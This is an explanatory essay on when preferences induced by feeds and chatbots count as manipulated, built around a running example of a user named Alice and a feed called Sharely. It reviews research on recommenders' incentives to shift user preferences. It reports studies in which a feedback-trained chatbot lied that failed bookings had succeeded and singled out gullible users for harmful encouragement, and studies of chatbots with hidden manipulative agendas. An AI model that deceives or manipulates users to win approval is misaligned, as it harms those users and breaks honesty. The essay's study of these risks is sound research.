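# Manipulation theories as a test of whether an induced preference is legitimate

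## What an induced preference is and what the test asks

An induced preference is a preference that a person has partly because an influencer produced or strengthened it. Everyone has many of them. They come from parents, friends, teachers, advertisers, political parties and, more recently, social media feeds and chatbots that companies tune to increase metrics such as minutes watched or ads clicked.

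When people object to an induced preference, they almost always object to the particular way it was induced, and they usually call such methods manipulation. Philosophers have developed several theories of what manipulation is, mostly with human manipulators in mind. These theories could serve as a test of whether an induced preference is legitimate, because a preference produced by manipulation may lack the standing that a person's preferences normally have.

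### Preferences, passing and lasting

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". It concerns value rather than fact, belongs to someone, and ranks one thing against another. Someone who says only that she likes both tea and coffee, for example, hasn't expressed a preference between them.

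Some economists treat preferences as nothing more than patterns of choice. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define them that way, without reference to mental states. On this view, a person who clicks on X when Y was available has shown a preference for X, and she has no separate preference that the click could misrepresent. Others hold that preferences are mental states that help cause choices. The question of legitimacy makes more sense on this second view, since it concerns something that persists between choices and that a person can endorse or regret.

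The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire contrasts Nora, who wants tea and is aware of wanting it, with Ben, who wants new skates for two or three months but isn't thinking about them for most of that time. Philosophers call a desire occurrent while it is playing some part in a person's mind and standing while it isn't. A passing desire ends with the mood, while a lasting preference persists even when nothing brings it to mind and resurfaces when a choice arises. Moods also make it harder to infer preferences from behavior. A parent may do more for a child when cheerful and wide awake than when tired and low, without wanting the child's welfare any less on the bad days. A burst of clicks late at night may therefore reflect the person's state at the time more than their lasting preferences.

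George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that changes in prices, incomes and information can explain addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing, while underlying preferences stay the same. If they were right, a feed could only give people true or false information, not change what they fundamentally want, and the problem of induced preferences would be a problem about belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives several reasons to think preferences do change: wants vary with hormones, blood sugar and age; adults remember loving things they now can't stand; and self-restraint, as a plan for one's future self, presupposes that a person's motives can change. Many real cases probably involve changes in both belief and preference, as when someone finds out what a thing is like and also comes to care about it more.

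### Alice's feed

In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, the philosopher Joris Graff (2025) imagines a social network called Sharely. One evening Alice logs in and sees many photographs of her friends at parties and clubs. She grows dissatisfied with her life, especially with having spent all her recent free evenings at home. Then an advertisement for a ticket seller appears. She follows the link and finds a concert the next weekend by a band she knows slightly and vaguely enjoys. She invites her friend Brandon and buys two tickets.

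An algorithm set the order of the posts. Sharely's parent company, Telos, rewards it for the time users spend on the site and for how often they click advertisements. From earlier data, the algorithm has learnt that people with profiles like Alice's tend to click on advertisements for late-night events after seeing friends at such events, especially in the evening. Nobody at Telos needed to think about Alice or concerts for this to happen.

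Alice also plans to spend some of her free evenings learning French. One concert does little harm to that plan. But Graff suggests that if the same thing keeps happening, she may start to question the plan, and eventually her picture of herself as someone curious about languages and cultures.

Graff leaves open whether Sharely's influence is manipulation, and he focuses on Alice's choices and commitments rather than on any new taste she acquires. The rest of this story extends his. Suppose the feed continues in the same way from October to March. Alice goes out with Brandon most weeks, and then with people she has met through him. By the end of the winter she prefers a night out to an evening at home with a French grammar, though in October she would have preferred the evening at home. The preference no longer depends on the photographs. It lasts through a week away from Sharely, and she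 arranges her work around it. The feed is one reason for the change, along with Brandon, the bands, and the fact that she has mostly enjoyed herself. The definition of an induced preference allows for this mix of causes, since it requires only that the influencer's activity be partly responsible.

### Manipulation, ordinary and wholesale

Manipulation sits between two clearer ways of influencing people. Rational persuasion offers a person reasons and leaves the decision to her. Coercion compels her, typically with a threat that hardly any reasonable person would defy. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) illustrates the middle ground with Irving, who has run out of reasons to offer Tonya. He might make her feel guilty about what she was planning to do, use charm, including flattery, to make her want to please him, or nag her.

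Some influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion seems innocent. A candidate who wears a good suit to an interview hopes to make an impression that the suit does little to justify, but it would be odd to call this manipulation. The word ordinarily refers to influence of this kind, on a person's beliefs, desires, emotions or choices, that people usually think objectionable. Philosophers disagree about what makes it so. On one account, manipulation bypasses the person's reasoning; on another, it leads her into a faulty belief, desire, emotion or pattern of attention; on a third, it is intentional influence by a method that the influencer did not choose in order to reveal reasons to her. Some philosophers would also include pressure short of coercion, such as nagging.

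In debates about free will, "manipulation" refers to something far more drastic. Philosophers imagine a supernatural being, a neurological engineer or a programme of brainwashing that rewrites all or most of a person's mind. The victim seems not to be free, and some philosophers argue that people in a deterministic universe would be no freer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation calls this global manipulation, to distinguish it from ordinary manipulation such as Irving's, and notes that few people have explored how the two are related.

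Alice's case is ordinary. The feed helped reverse her ranking of two ways to spend an evening but left most of her mind unchanged. She can use her other values and her memories to judge the new preference. Someone whose mind had been completely rewritten couldn't do this in the same way, because anything she used to judge the preference would have been rewritten too. Verdicts about brainwashing therefore don't automatically apply to Alice, although the distinction could become less clear if a feed spent years reshaping someone's whole conception of herself.

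### The two steps

According to the encyclopedia entry, a theory of manipulation should answer two questions. The identification question is which influences are manipulative, and the evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong.

Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the stakes. For example, an interrogator seems justified in manipulating a terrorist into revealing where she hid a bomb. A milder view is that manipulation is wrong pro tanto, meaning it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. The main explanations for why it is wrong are the harm it does, the damage to the person's autonomy, and the disrespect of treating someone like a device.

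How we define manipulation limits what we can say about when it is wrong, and vice versa. A philosopher who defines manipulation as all influence other than persuasion and coercion, and holds that it is always wrong, must also condemn wearing a suit to impress a job interviewer, since that influences the interviewer without persuasion or coercion.

Both questions concern the influencer's conduct, and a fault in that conduct may or may not make the resulting preference illegitimate. In another of the entry's cases, Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. It would have been better if he had found an honest way to help, but it would be strange to tell Tonya afterwards that her wish to stay away doesn't count. By contrast, medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of consent,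 so a patient whose doctor manipulated her into agreeing to an operation has not validly agreed, even if the operation would do her good.

Alice resembles neither woman very closely. Tonya had already made up her mind to leave, whereas Alice had no settled taste for nights out that the feed could have protected. And consent is a permission that one person gives another for a particular act, while Alice's preference is addressed to nobody and stays with her, open to second thoughts. So her case needs an argument of its own, and the test has two steps:

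1. Was the influence that produced or strengthened the preference manipulative?
2. If it was, does the preference lose authority because of that?

Preferences ordinarily have authority, meaning that others can act on them without asking for a defense. If someone prefers Thai food, for example, that is normally enough for a friend who is booking a restaurant. A preference that keeps this authority is legitimate. A taint is a loss of authority because of how the preference came about. The test is therefore about a preference's history, not about whether concerts are a better use of an evening than French.

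How broadly a theory defines manipulation at step one matters a lot at step two. If it counts most everyday influence as manipulation, then most preferences come from manipulation, and either that origin does little to undermine a preference's legitimacy or almost nobody has a legitimate preference.

A preference that gets a "no" at step one might still be defective for some reason other than manipulation. How much room there is for such reasons is disputed. *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, part of a recent exchange about what AI systems do to their users' values, treats alienation from one's own identity as a problem that designers must take into account. It attributes to Aboodi the opposing view that inauthentic shifts in values may be an issue when manipulation causes them but are not an independent problem. If Aboodi is right, the manipulation test catches nearly all the problems in this area.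 If not, Alice could have a complaint even against a feed that passed the test.

### What "illegitimate" may mean

Calling a preference illegitimate may mean denying that it is the person's own. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, explains one version of this idea using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's point that people have desires about their desires. Brown's example is a lawyer who took up the law to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to keep being one, but on reflection she doesn't endorse that want, and she truly wants to paint. By this measure, Alice's preference is her own if, on reflection, she is glad to be someone who likes going out, but not if she sets off every Friday wishing she still cared about French. An outside origin doesn't settle whether a preference is someone's own, because, as Brown observes, recommendations from friends, relatives and guidebooks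 help to make people who they are. Graff doubts that a purely inward measure can be enough, because the attitudes with which a person endorses a desire may themselves be products of manipulation or an oppressive upbringing. In that case, their agreement with one another proves little.

Another objection is that Alice's preference is poor evidence of what is good for her. Some philosophers think that a person's welfare consists in the satisfaction of her preferences, usually counting only those she would have after careful deliberation with full information. Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson make the more modest claim that preferences are good but fallible evidence of welfare. *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2015) objects that someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough to serve as evidence.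 This objection is stronger for induced preferences like Alice's, because Sharely's algorithm would have steered her towards nights out whether or not they suited her, provided that people like her clicked. But she has now had a winter of nights out and would probably have stopped if they had made her miserable, so her preference regains some of its value as evidence.

This complaint is independent of the one about ownership. Alice might wholeheartedly endorse her new life even though it ruins her sleep and drains her savings. Or she might feel that the preference isn't really her own, yet be much better off for having it.

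The remaining complaint is that other people are not entitled to rely on the preference when deciding how to treat Alice, or to profit from it. Whether this is right can depend on who the other person is. Brandon, who knows nothing about the algorithm, invites Alice to another concert in March because she likes concerts, and he seems to have done nothing wrong. Telos sells advertisers access to a user who likes concerts. If anyone objects, Telos can reply that it only gives people what they want, but this reply is much weaker from Telos than it would be from Brandon, because Telos's feed helped to produce the want.

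## How a system that optimizes a target comes to change what people want

Sharely's algorithm helped change what Alice wants, although nobody at Telos had Alice or concerts in mind. An optimizing system tries out or predicts the effects of its outputs and keeps those that score best on a set target, called its objective. It can end up changing people's preferences whenever its outputs affect what people want and what they want affects its score.

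### From clicks to rankings and back

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe how one of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, chooses which videos to show. When a user opens the app, the system narrows billions of videos to several million candidates. For each user it stores an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarizes what her past viewing suggests about her tastes. From the embedding, the features of each video and facts such as the time of day, the system predicts how long she would watch and whether she would like or share the video. It combines these predictions into a score, with weights that reflect the company's business goals, and sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to her phone. Her responses then feed into later predictions. The system gets a lot of this feedback, because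 a typical user's feed runs to about 400 videos a day and she watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds.

Chatbot developers can run a slower version of the same loop. They release a model, collect users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, adjust the model to make popular kinds of reply more likely, and release it again.

Neither loop needs to represent anyone's reasons or weaknesses. Sharely's algorithm needn't contain anything that stands for loneliness or for the point of learning French. If some users click because they are lonely and others because they have thought it over and want a night out, their clicks may look the same in the data. So the system can come to exploit a weakness that its data don't distinguish from a good reason, whether or not it can be said to intend anything.

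The company's intentions may not matter much either. In spring 2022 the Chinese platform ran a campaign to get people to go to bed, with short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform slightly raised these videos' scores for a randomly chosen tenth of users, until one of the videos had appeared in the user's feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the first group, and overall use was 2.18% higher. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

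Their explanation is that the system had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It had shown these users few such videos, so it had few responses to correct its estimate with. The reminders produced new responses, and the system then showed them more celebrity videos. On this account, the feed changed without any change in the users' tastes. Viewing data alone can't rule out that the extra videos also strengthened the taste, but the case is a reason not to treat every rise in viewing as a new preference.

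A feed could nonetheless change tastes in well-documented ways. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected option less. This happens most often when the initial preference is weak or uncertain. Alice only vaguely enjoyed the band when she bought the tickets, so choosing to buy them could have strengthened her preference.

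### Incentives that run through a person

Researchers use causal influence diagrams to work out which parts of the world a system could gain by changing. In these diagrams, squares stand for the system's decisions, diamonds for its score and circles for everything else that matters, while arrows show what affects what. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw one for a recommender that chooses posts and is scored by the number of clicks. One arrow runs from the posts to the clicks, because people click on posts that suit them. Another path runs through the user's opinions, because posts can change her opinions and her opinions affect what she clicks on.

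The second route gives the recommender what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive. Let U be the score and X some variable, such as the user's opinions. Now imagine that X responds as if the system had produced a different output, d, while everything else responds to the actual output. Call the resulting score U(X_d). There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

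E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U],

where E is the expected value given what the system has observed. In other words, the output's effect on the user's opinions makes a difference to the score in its own right.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through X, to the score, so checking for one requires no numbers. The user's original opinions, for example, affect her clicks, but no arrow leads from the posts to those opinions, so the system has no incentive to control them. Likewise, if a feed ruins people's sleep but sleep doesn't affect clicks, the system has no incentive to ruin it, even if every optimal policy does so as a side effect. The method can't show how strong an incentive is, and it depends on drawing the right arrows.

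*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) extends the diagram over time. It imagines two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one because he is interested in politics and the other because his friends were in the cover photos. The system's records for the two are identical, but the students will respond differently to an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a circle for the interests that the records don't capture. An arrow runs from each recommendation to this circle, since what people read can change their interests, and another runs from the circle to their later clicks. If the system's score includes those later clicks, there is an incentive to change the interests.

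To remove the incentive, Everitt and colleagues suggest scoring the recommender on the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would have made with her original preferences, so that changing those preferences wouldn't raise its score. Kasirzadeh and Evans reply that such a model goes out of date. If a user became interested in politics on her own, the recommender would keep making recommendations as if she hadn't.

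*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) takes a more general approach, illustrated with a person standing on a short path beside a river. An ordinary optimizing agent pushes the person into the water and takes the short path. The redesigned agent gets no credit for results it achieves by moving the person, so it takes the long way round. In a feed, this design is meant to stop the system from changing people's preferences in order to raise its score, though preferences could still change as a by-product.

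A system with an incentive to change people's preferences might not act on it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons: the system may have too little data, training or capacity, or its training may have settled on a policy that is better than similar policies but not the best. To test whether a system does exploit the incentive, Kasirzadeh and Evans propose comparing the policy it learned with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. If the two policies would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the system is exploiting its influence over preferences. Nobody can run this comparison on a live platform, but it's easy to run in a simulation.

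### Why the time horizon matters

A system's horizon is the period over which it adds up its score. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that a recommender can't get someone addicted in a single step, but might do so over many.

Suppose Sharely shows videos and Alice currently likes French lessons, which she watches for 30 minutes a day. Sharely could show her clips of concerts and clubs instead. For the first three days, she finds these only mildly interesting and watches for 20 minutes a day. By the fourth day she has acquired a taste for them, and from then on she watches for 45 minutes a day. Over ten days, the lessons yield 30 × 10 = 300 minutes, and the clips yield (20 × 3) + (45 × 7) = 375.

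If the system's score covers a single day, the lessons score higher, with 30 minutes to the clips' 20. The same happens every day after that, because Alice never gets through the three dull days that would change her taste. Over five days, the two options tie at 150 minutes each, and any longer horizon favors changing her taste. Over ten days, the clips lead by 75 minutes.

Many systems give future rewards less weight instead of ignoring all rewards after a fixed date, and the effect is similar. If each day's minutes count for 80% as much as the previous day's, the clips still score higher over the ten days. At 75%, the lessons score slightly higher.

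The ten-day system doesn't need to understand Alice any better than the one-day system does. Engineers could try two versions of the ranking on two groups of users and keep the one with more minutes after ten days. But the trial of the clips has to last long enough. If the system drops any option that does badly on its first day, it will keep serving French lessons even though switching to the clips would raise its ten-day score.

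A short horizon doesn't completely prevent preference change, though. If Alice would watch the clips for 31 minutes on the first day, the one-day system would choose them too, and her taste would change as a by-product.

### Experiments with simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested their idea on a simulated political feed. On each of 30 turns, the system recommended an item from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each of the five simulated users had a probability of clicking on each kind. A strongly left-wing user, for example, started with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing items and a 10% chance for each of the others. The researchers also added a rule that showing left-wing or right-wing users material from the other side made them more likely to click on their own side's material later. They based the rule on field evidence that exposure to opposing views can increase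 polarization.

The system used Q-learning, which estimates through trial and error how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. Its only information about a user was how many items of each kind it had recommended and how many the user had clicked on. With a left-wing user, it spent most of the first quarter of the session identifying which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing items, though the user seldom clicked on them. In the second half it recommended left-wing items, which the user now liked more. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It recommended centrist items to the centrist user, whom it couldn't polarize.

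A much simpler policy, which recommended at random for ten turns and then stuck with whatever had done best, did about as well. The system didn't need to polarize people to do well, yet it learned to do so each time the researchers retrained it. Since they built in the rule that made polarization possible, the simulation shows that a standard learning method will find a way to polarize people if there is one, but not that real people can be polarized this way.

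Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to measure how much a feed changes people's preferences. They represented each user's preferences and each item as lists of numbers, and the better the two lists matched, the more the user valued the item. Their simulated users gradually shifted towards preferences that the available content could more easily satisfy. Some preferences also made users' choices more predictable, which allowed a recommender to get more engagement.

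The measure takes the items a user chose and values them twice, first by her present preferences and then by the preferences she might have had otherwise. A large gap between the two values is a warning sign. For the alternative preferences, the researchers used both the ones she started with and her "natural" preferences, meaning those she would have developed with a feed that recommended items at random. The table gives average totals for 1,000 simulated runs.

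| Recommender | Value by present preferences | Value by starting preferences | Value by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender did best when judged by the preferences it had helped produce, but the items its users chose would have been worth nothing by the preferences they started with. The short-horizon recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction, though less far. The penalty removed most of the problem but reduced engagement somewhat, as expected, since it rewarded the system for doing well on the other two measures. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues acknowledge that they set up the simulation so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change preferences, and that real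 people's preferences are more complicated.

Choosing the baseline is difficult even in principle. Starting preferences are easy to define, but using them treats every change as suspect, including changes that come from growing up or reading the news. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues would ideally compare a user with someone who had access to all content and could take it all in. Since no such person exists, they settled for the random feed. But a random feed also influences people. In their simulation, it pushed users slightly in the opposite direction from the other recommenders.

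In Alice's case, the baseline could be Alice as she was in October, Alice with a random feed, Alice with posts in chronological order, or Alice without Sharely. If Brandon would have taken her to concerts anyway, the last comparison would show only a small effect. Each baseline gives a different estimate of how much of her preference is due to the feed, and none is obviously neutral. Her preference is induced even if the feed contributed only a little to it, but a penalty on the system depends on the baseline, because someone has to decide which changes to penalize.

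Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied chatbots rather than feeds. They further trained a small language model, which its developer had already trained to be safe, on thumbs up and thumbs down from users simulated by other language models. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and told users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. When the researchers filtered out conversations that another model judged harmful, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead tried to talk users out of making them.

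In one set of conversations, only 2% of users gave a thumbs up to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their background information and harmfully encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. At first the background information described them as gullible or overdependent, but the result held when Williams and colleagues removed that description, so the model needed only some cue that went along with a thumbs up.

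Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They suspect that their training method was too unstable over longer horizons to benefit from them. That would fit the theory, but the experiment supports only the claim that optimizing for feedback can produce harmful influence, and doesn't show that longer horizons make it worse. It measured simulated feedback, how harmful the replies were and, in some conversations, whether the simulated user went ahead with a harmful action, but it did not measure lasting preferences.

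### Experiments with people

To show that a system has given people a lasting preference, an experiment would need to assign people to the system at random, measure how they rank some options, and measure again after the influence has stopped. Ideally it would also vary the system's objective. The result would still need careful interpretation because, as Kanwal and Tran note, the way researchers ask about a preference can help form it. They also distinguish short-term wants from practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and values. A change in a short-term want, such as what someone clicks on tonight, may not change the other three.

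Most experiments with chatbots measure beliefs or immediate choices. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on public policy, finance or health. Some then discussed it for at least five turns with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side and, for part of this group, to use particular manipulative techniques. A control group read one-sided information cards instead. Everyone then rated the position again and decided whether to make each of two commitments, one in principle and one involving money.

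The model changed both beliefs and behavior, by amounts that varied between topics and countries. How often it used manipulative techniques didn't consistently predict how successful it was. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied 1,035 people who asked a chatbot for everyday advice, some of whom used a version with a hidden agenda. They similarly found that automated ratings of how manipulative a conversation was didn't correlate with how far the person's belief moved. So how much someone's mind changes is poor evidence of whether the method was manipulative. In both experiments, the researchers told the model what to aim for, and it did not learn from these participants' responses what worked. The experiments are evidence of what a chatbot can do to people in one sitting, not of what the optimization loop would lead it to do.

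Field experiments on social media last longer. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and moved towards conservative positions. The effects were moderate. These users were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to think the investigations into Trump were unacceptable.

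Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had little effect, and earlier experiments on Meta's platforms had also found no political effects from turning the algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the first exposure has lasting effects, rather than that the algorithm never had any. The algorithmic feed led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they would generally still see in a chronological feed. The effect may therefore have persisted partly because of the accounts people followed, and only partly because the people themselves had changed. Still, a ranking of political issues is a preference in the ordinary sense, and the experiment is strong evidence that a feed can shift one over several weeks. It found no detectable effect on which party people identified with, which is probably a more deeply held commitment.

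*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) comes closer to varying the objective. Researchers assigned 9,386 social media users either to their platform's normal ranking or to one of five alternatives, four designed to reduce polarization and one to increase knowledge of the news. Changing the ranking had statistically significant effects on polarization, positive experiences and time spent on the platform. But the polarization result is about attitudes to politics and political opponents rather than what people want for their own lives.

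Two studies of chatbots examine wants more directly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people talked for a month to chatbots that researchers had adjusted to seek a relationship with the user or to avoid one. The researchers strengthened or weakened a pattern in the model's internal activity, which let them control precisely how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship. Relationship-seeking chatbots increased every measure of attachment. Distress at the thought of separation rose by about 1.9 percentage points a week across all groups, and faster among people whose chatbots sought a relationship more strongly. Meanwhile, the quality of the relationship declined.

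Attachment was greatest with moderately relationship-seeking chatbots. The researchers set the levels themselves, but a company that tested many levels and kept the one that brought the most people back might well arrive at a similar setting, without anyone having decided to make users attached. Someone who would be upset to lose a chatbot presumably wants to keep it, though distress at separation isn't quite a preference.

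*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) measures a preference in the strict sense, by having people choose between an AI and a human. In two experiments, people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI the next time. However, they chose immediately after the conversation, so the result might reflect only what was freshest in their minds. The researchers therefore ran another experiment with OpenAI in which people talked to an AI every day for a month. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked, to see how the content of the conversations affected any change in preference.

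## Manipulation as hidden influence that bypasses reason

An experiment can show that a feed or a chatbot changed what someone wants, but not whether the influence was manipulative. One popular view is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Some philosophers interpret this idea more strictly than others, and the interpretation greatly affects how many induced preferences count as products of manipulation.

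### Three ways of getting round someone's reasoning

On the strictest reading, the influence produces behavior with no input from deliberation. The usual illustration is an imaginary subliminal advertisement in which the words "Drink Coke" flash past too quickly for anyone to notice, and people go and buy a Coke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation notes that popular accounts almost certainly exaggerate how well such tricks work. The philosopher Eric Cave adds motive manipulation, which works through unconscious motives that aren't among a person's "concerns", his term for the things she consciously cares about. A case that Gorin (2014) discusses in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* fits this idea. Someone who has grudgingly agreed to go to a play with a friend stirs up the friend's half-buried compulsion to check the stove when they are halfway to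 the theater. The friend turns back, and they miss the play.

Cave doesn't claim that all manipulation works this way, and if it did, hardly anything would count as manipulation. Irving's guilt trips, flattery and nagging all give Tonya something to think about, and Alice also thought about what she saw on Sharely. She may have deliberated poorly before she bought the tickets, but her deliberation played a part throughout. On the strict reading, then, Sharely didn't manipulate her, and almost no other feed would count as manipulative either. At most, the strict reading would apply to a habit that conditioning alone had produced, such as reaching for the phone in every idle moment.

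A less demanding reading requires only that the influence be hidden from the person. The political theorist Alan Ware holds in *The Concept of Manipulation* (1981) that someone is manipulated only if she doesn't know, or doesn't understand, how another person is affecting her choices. She can deliberate for weeks and still be manipulated if she remains ignorant of the influence.

The loosest reading counts any non-rational influence on a person's deliberation as manipulation. It draws on Joseph Raz, who wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, doesn't interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". Because Raz mentions preferences, his description suits this question better than accounts that deal only with choices.

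### A definition built on hiddenness

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum developed an especially influential version of the view that manipulation is hidden influence. Their shorter article of the same year, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision-making by targeting and exploiting her decision-making vulnerabilities.

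An influence is covert if the person isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting her decision. The second condition matters because people overlook many things they could easily notice. A shopper may pay no attention to the slow music in a store, but she would hear it if she stopped to wonder why she was lingering.

The influencer must also intend the influence to be hidden. People know and accept that causes they don't notice affect their decisions. But Susser and colleagues argue that people don't expect someone to be secretly meddling.

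Vulnerabilities include biases that almost everyone shares, such as giving too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind, and weaknesses specific to one person, such as money trouble or a particular fear. Manipulation must be hidden, but it doesn't strictly have to exploit a vulnerability. Exploiting one is a way to influence someone without her noticing, and the more closely the influencer tailors the method to her, the more worrying the manipulation is.

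Susser and colleagues explain why hiddenness matters with the example of a person who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. Some friends parade fine martinis in front of him. Other friends want him to stay sober, so they post articles about alcohol and weight gain where they know he'll see them, without telling him why. Susser and colleagues think only the second group manipulates him, even though it leads him to what he considers the better decision. He knows what the first group is up to and can take it into account. When he acts on the articles, he carries out someone else's plan while believing it is entirely his own. This harms his authorship of the decision even if the manipulator means well, though a large enough benefit may outweigh the harm.

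Susser and colleagues consider digital technology unusually well suited to manipulation. People reveal their vulnerabilities through what they do online, and platforms can adapt to each user and send a notification when it is most likely to work. People also stop noticing familiar devices, as they stop noticing their eyeglasses, because they are focused on the content. A single platform can reach billions of people. Not all targeting is manipulative, however. A doctor who advertises on a health website is only giving information to people who are looking for it. But Susser and colleagues would condemn a psychiatrist's advertisements if they appeared only to people whom a platform suspected of having depression, at the times of day when those people felt worst.

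### What Alice would have to know

To apply this account to Alice, we need to know what she understood about the influence at the time, what she could easily have found out, and whether anyone meant to hide it from her.

If she knew, as many users do, that an algorithm chooses the posts and that the company tunes it to keep people on the site, would the influence still be hidden? The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a similar problem for definitions based on hiddenness by asking whether a government that puts graphic health warnings on cigarette packs must also explain the psychology that makes them effective. Susser and colleagues reply that it needn't, because a smoker can tell roughly who put the picture there, why, and how it is supposed to work. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce the warnings in the hope that smokers would take up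 drinking instead. On this view, an influence is hidden when it defeats assumptions that people can usually rely on.

This suggests that rough knowledge is enough. But Susser and colleagues set a higher standard when they discuss a Facebook document leaked in 2017. According to an Australian newspaper, the document described how the company could detect when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook denied offering tools to target advertisements on that basis. Susser and colleagues say that if it did, the practice was clearly manipulative, partly because few teenagers would know why they were seeing a particular advertisement at that moment. Knowing that an algorithm chose it would not be enough to tell them why.

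The two standards fit together if we ask what Alice was assuming. She probably took the photographs as a fair sample of how her friends spend their evenings. If the algorithm picked out the parties and left out the nights at home, that assumption was false, and she couldn't have known which way to correct it just from knowing that an algorithm was involved. She probably also thought it a coincidence that the advertisement came straight after the photographs. She needed to know that such photographs made people like her more likely to click on the advertisement. She could have understood this without seeing the code, but she couldn't have worked it out by examining her own motives.

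It's possible that nobody could have told her. The algorithm exploited a pattern in millions of clicks, and perhaps no engineer at Telos ever looked at it. If so, the influence was hidden from everyone, but not on purpose. Whether it was manipulation then depends on whether manipulation requires intention, which is a separate dispute. Susser and colleagues soften that requirement somewhat by shifting from manipulation to manipulative practices, which they define as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Telos might well be guilty of those, because a reasonable person who lets a system learn from clicks, and gives users no idea what it has learned, should expect it to find some weaknesses.

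The account is mainly about decisions, so it is harder to apply to a lasting preference. Alice's taste for going out grew over a winter. The selection of photographs and the timing of the advertisements were hidden from her, but Brandon's invitations and the music were not. Under this test, some of the influences on her preference can count as manipulation and others not, but the account does not specify how large the hidden part must be before the preference as a whole counts as a product of manipulation.

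### What disclosure can do

If influence is manipulative because it is hidden, explaining it seems to solve the problem. Suppose that, from October, Sharely had explained beside every post why Alice was seeing it. The influence would have been open, so on this account it wouldn't have been manipulation, even if she had clicked on all the same things and ended up with the same preference.

Susser and colleagues doubt that ordinary notices can make a person understand who is influencing her, how and why. A short notice leaves out much of this information, and a thorough one overwhelms the reader. The problem is worse for feeds than for most products, since hardly anyone would read an explanation beside every post.

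Even when people recognize an influence, they may not be able to resist it. Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues (2021), in *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, surveyed 406 people in Britain about "dark patterns", interface designs that steer users towards choices that benefit the company. Participants looked at ten interfaces for 10 to 40 seconds each. Nine contained dark patterns, such as a preselected option or a decline button that read "No thanks, I like wearing lame clothes". Most participants (59%) correctly identified the manipulative element in at least five of the nine. Participants also generally agreed that online designs influenced their own behavior. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues conclude that being aware of this influence doesn't equip people to oppose it.

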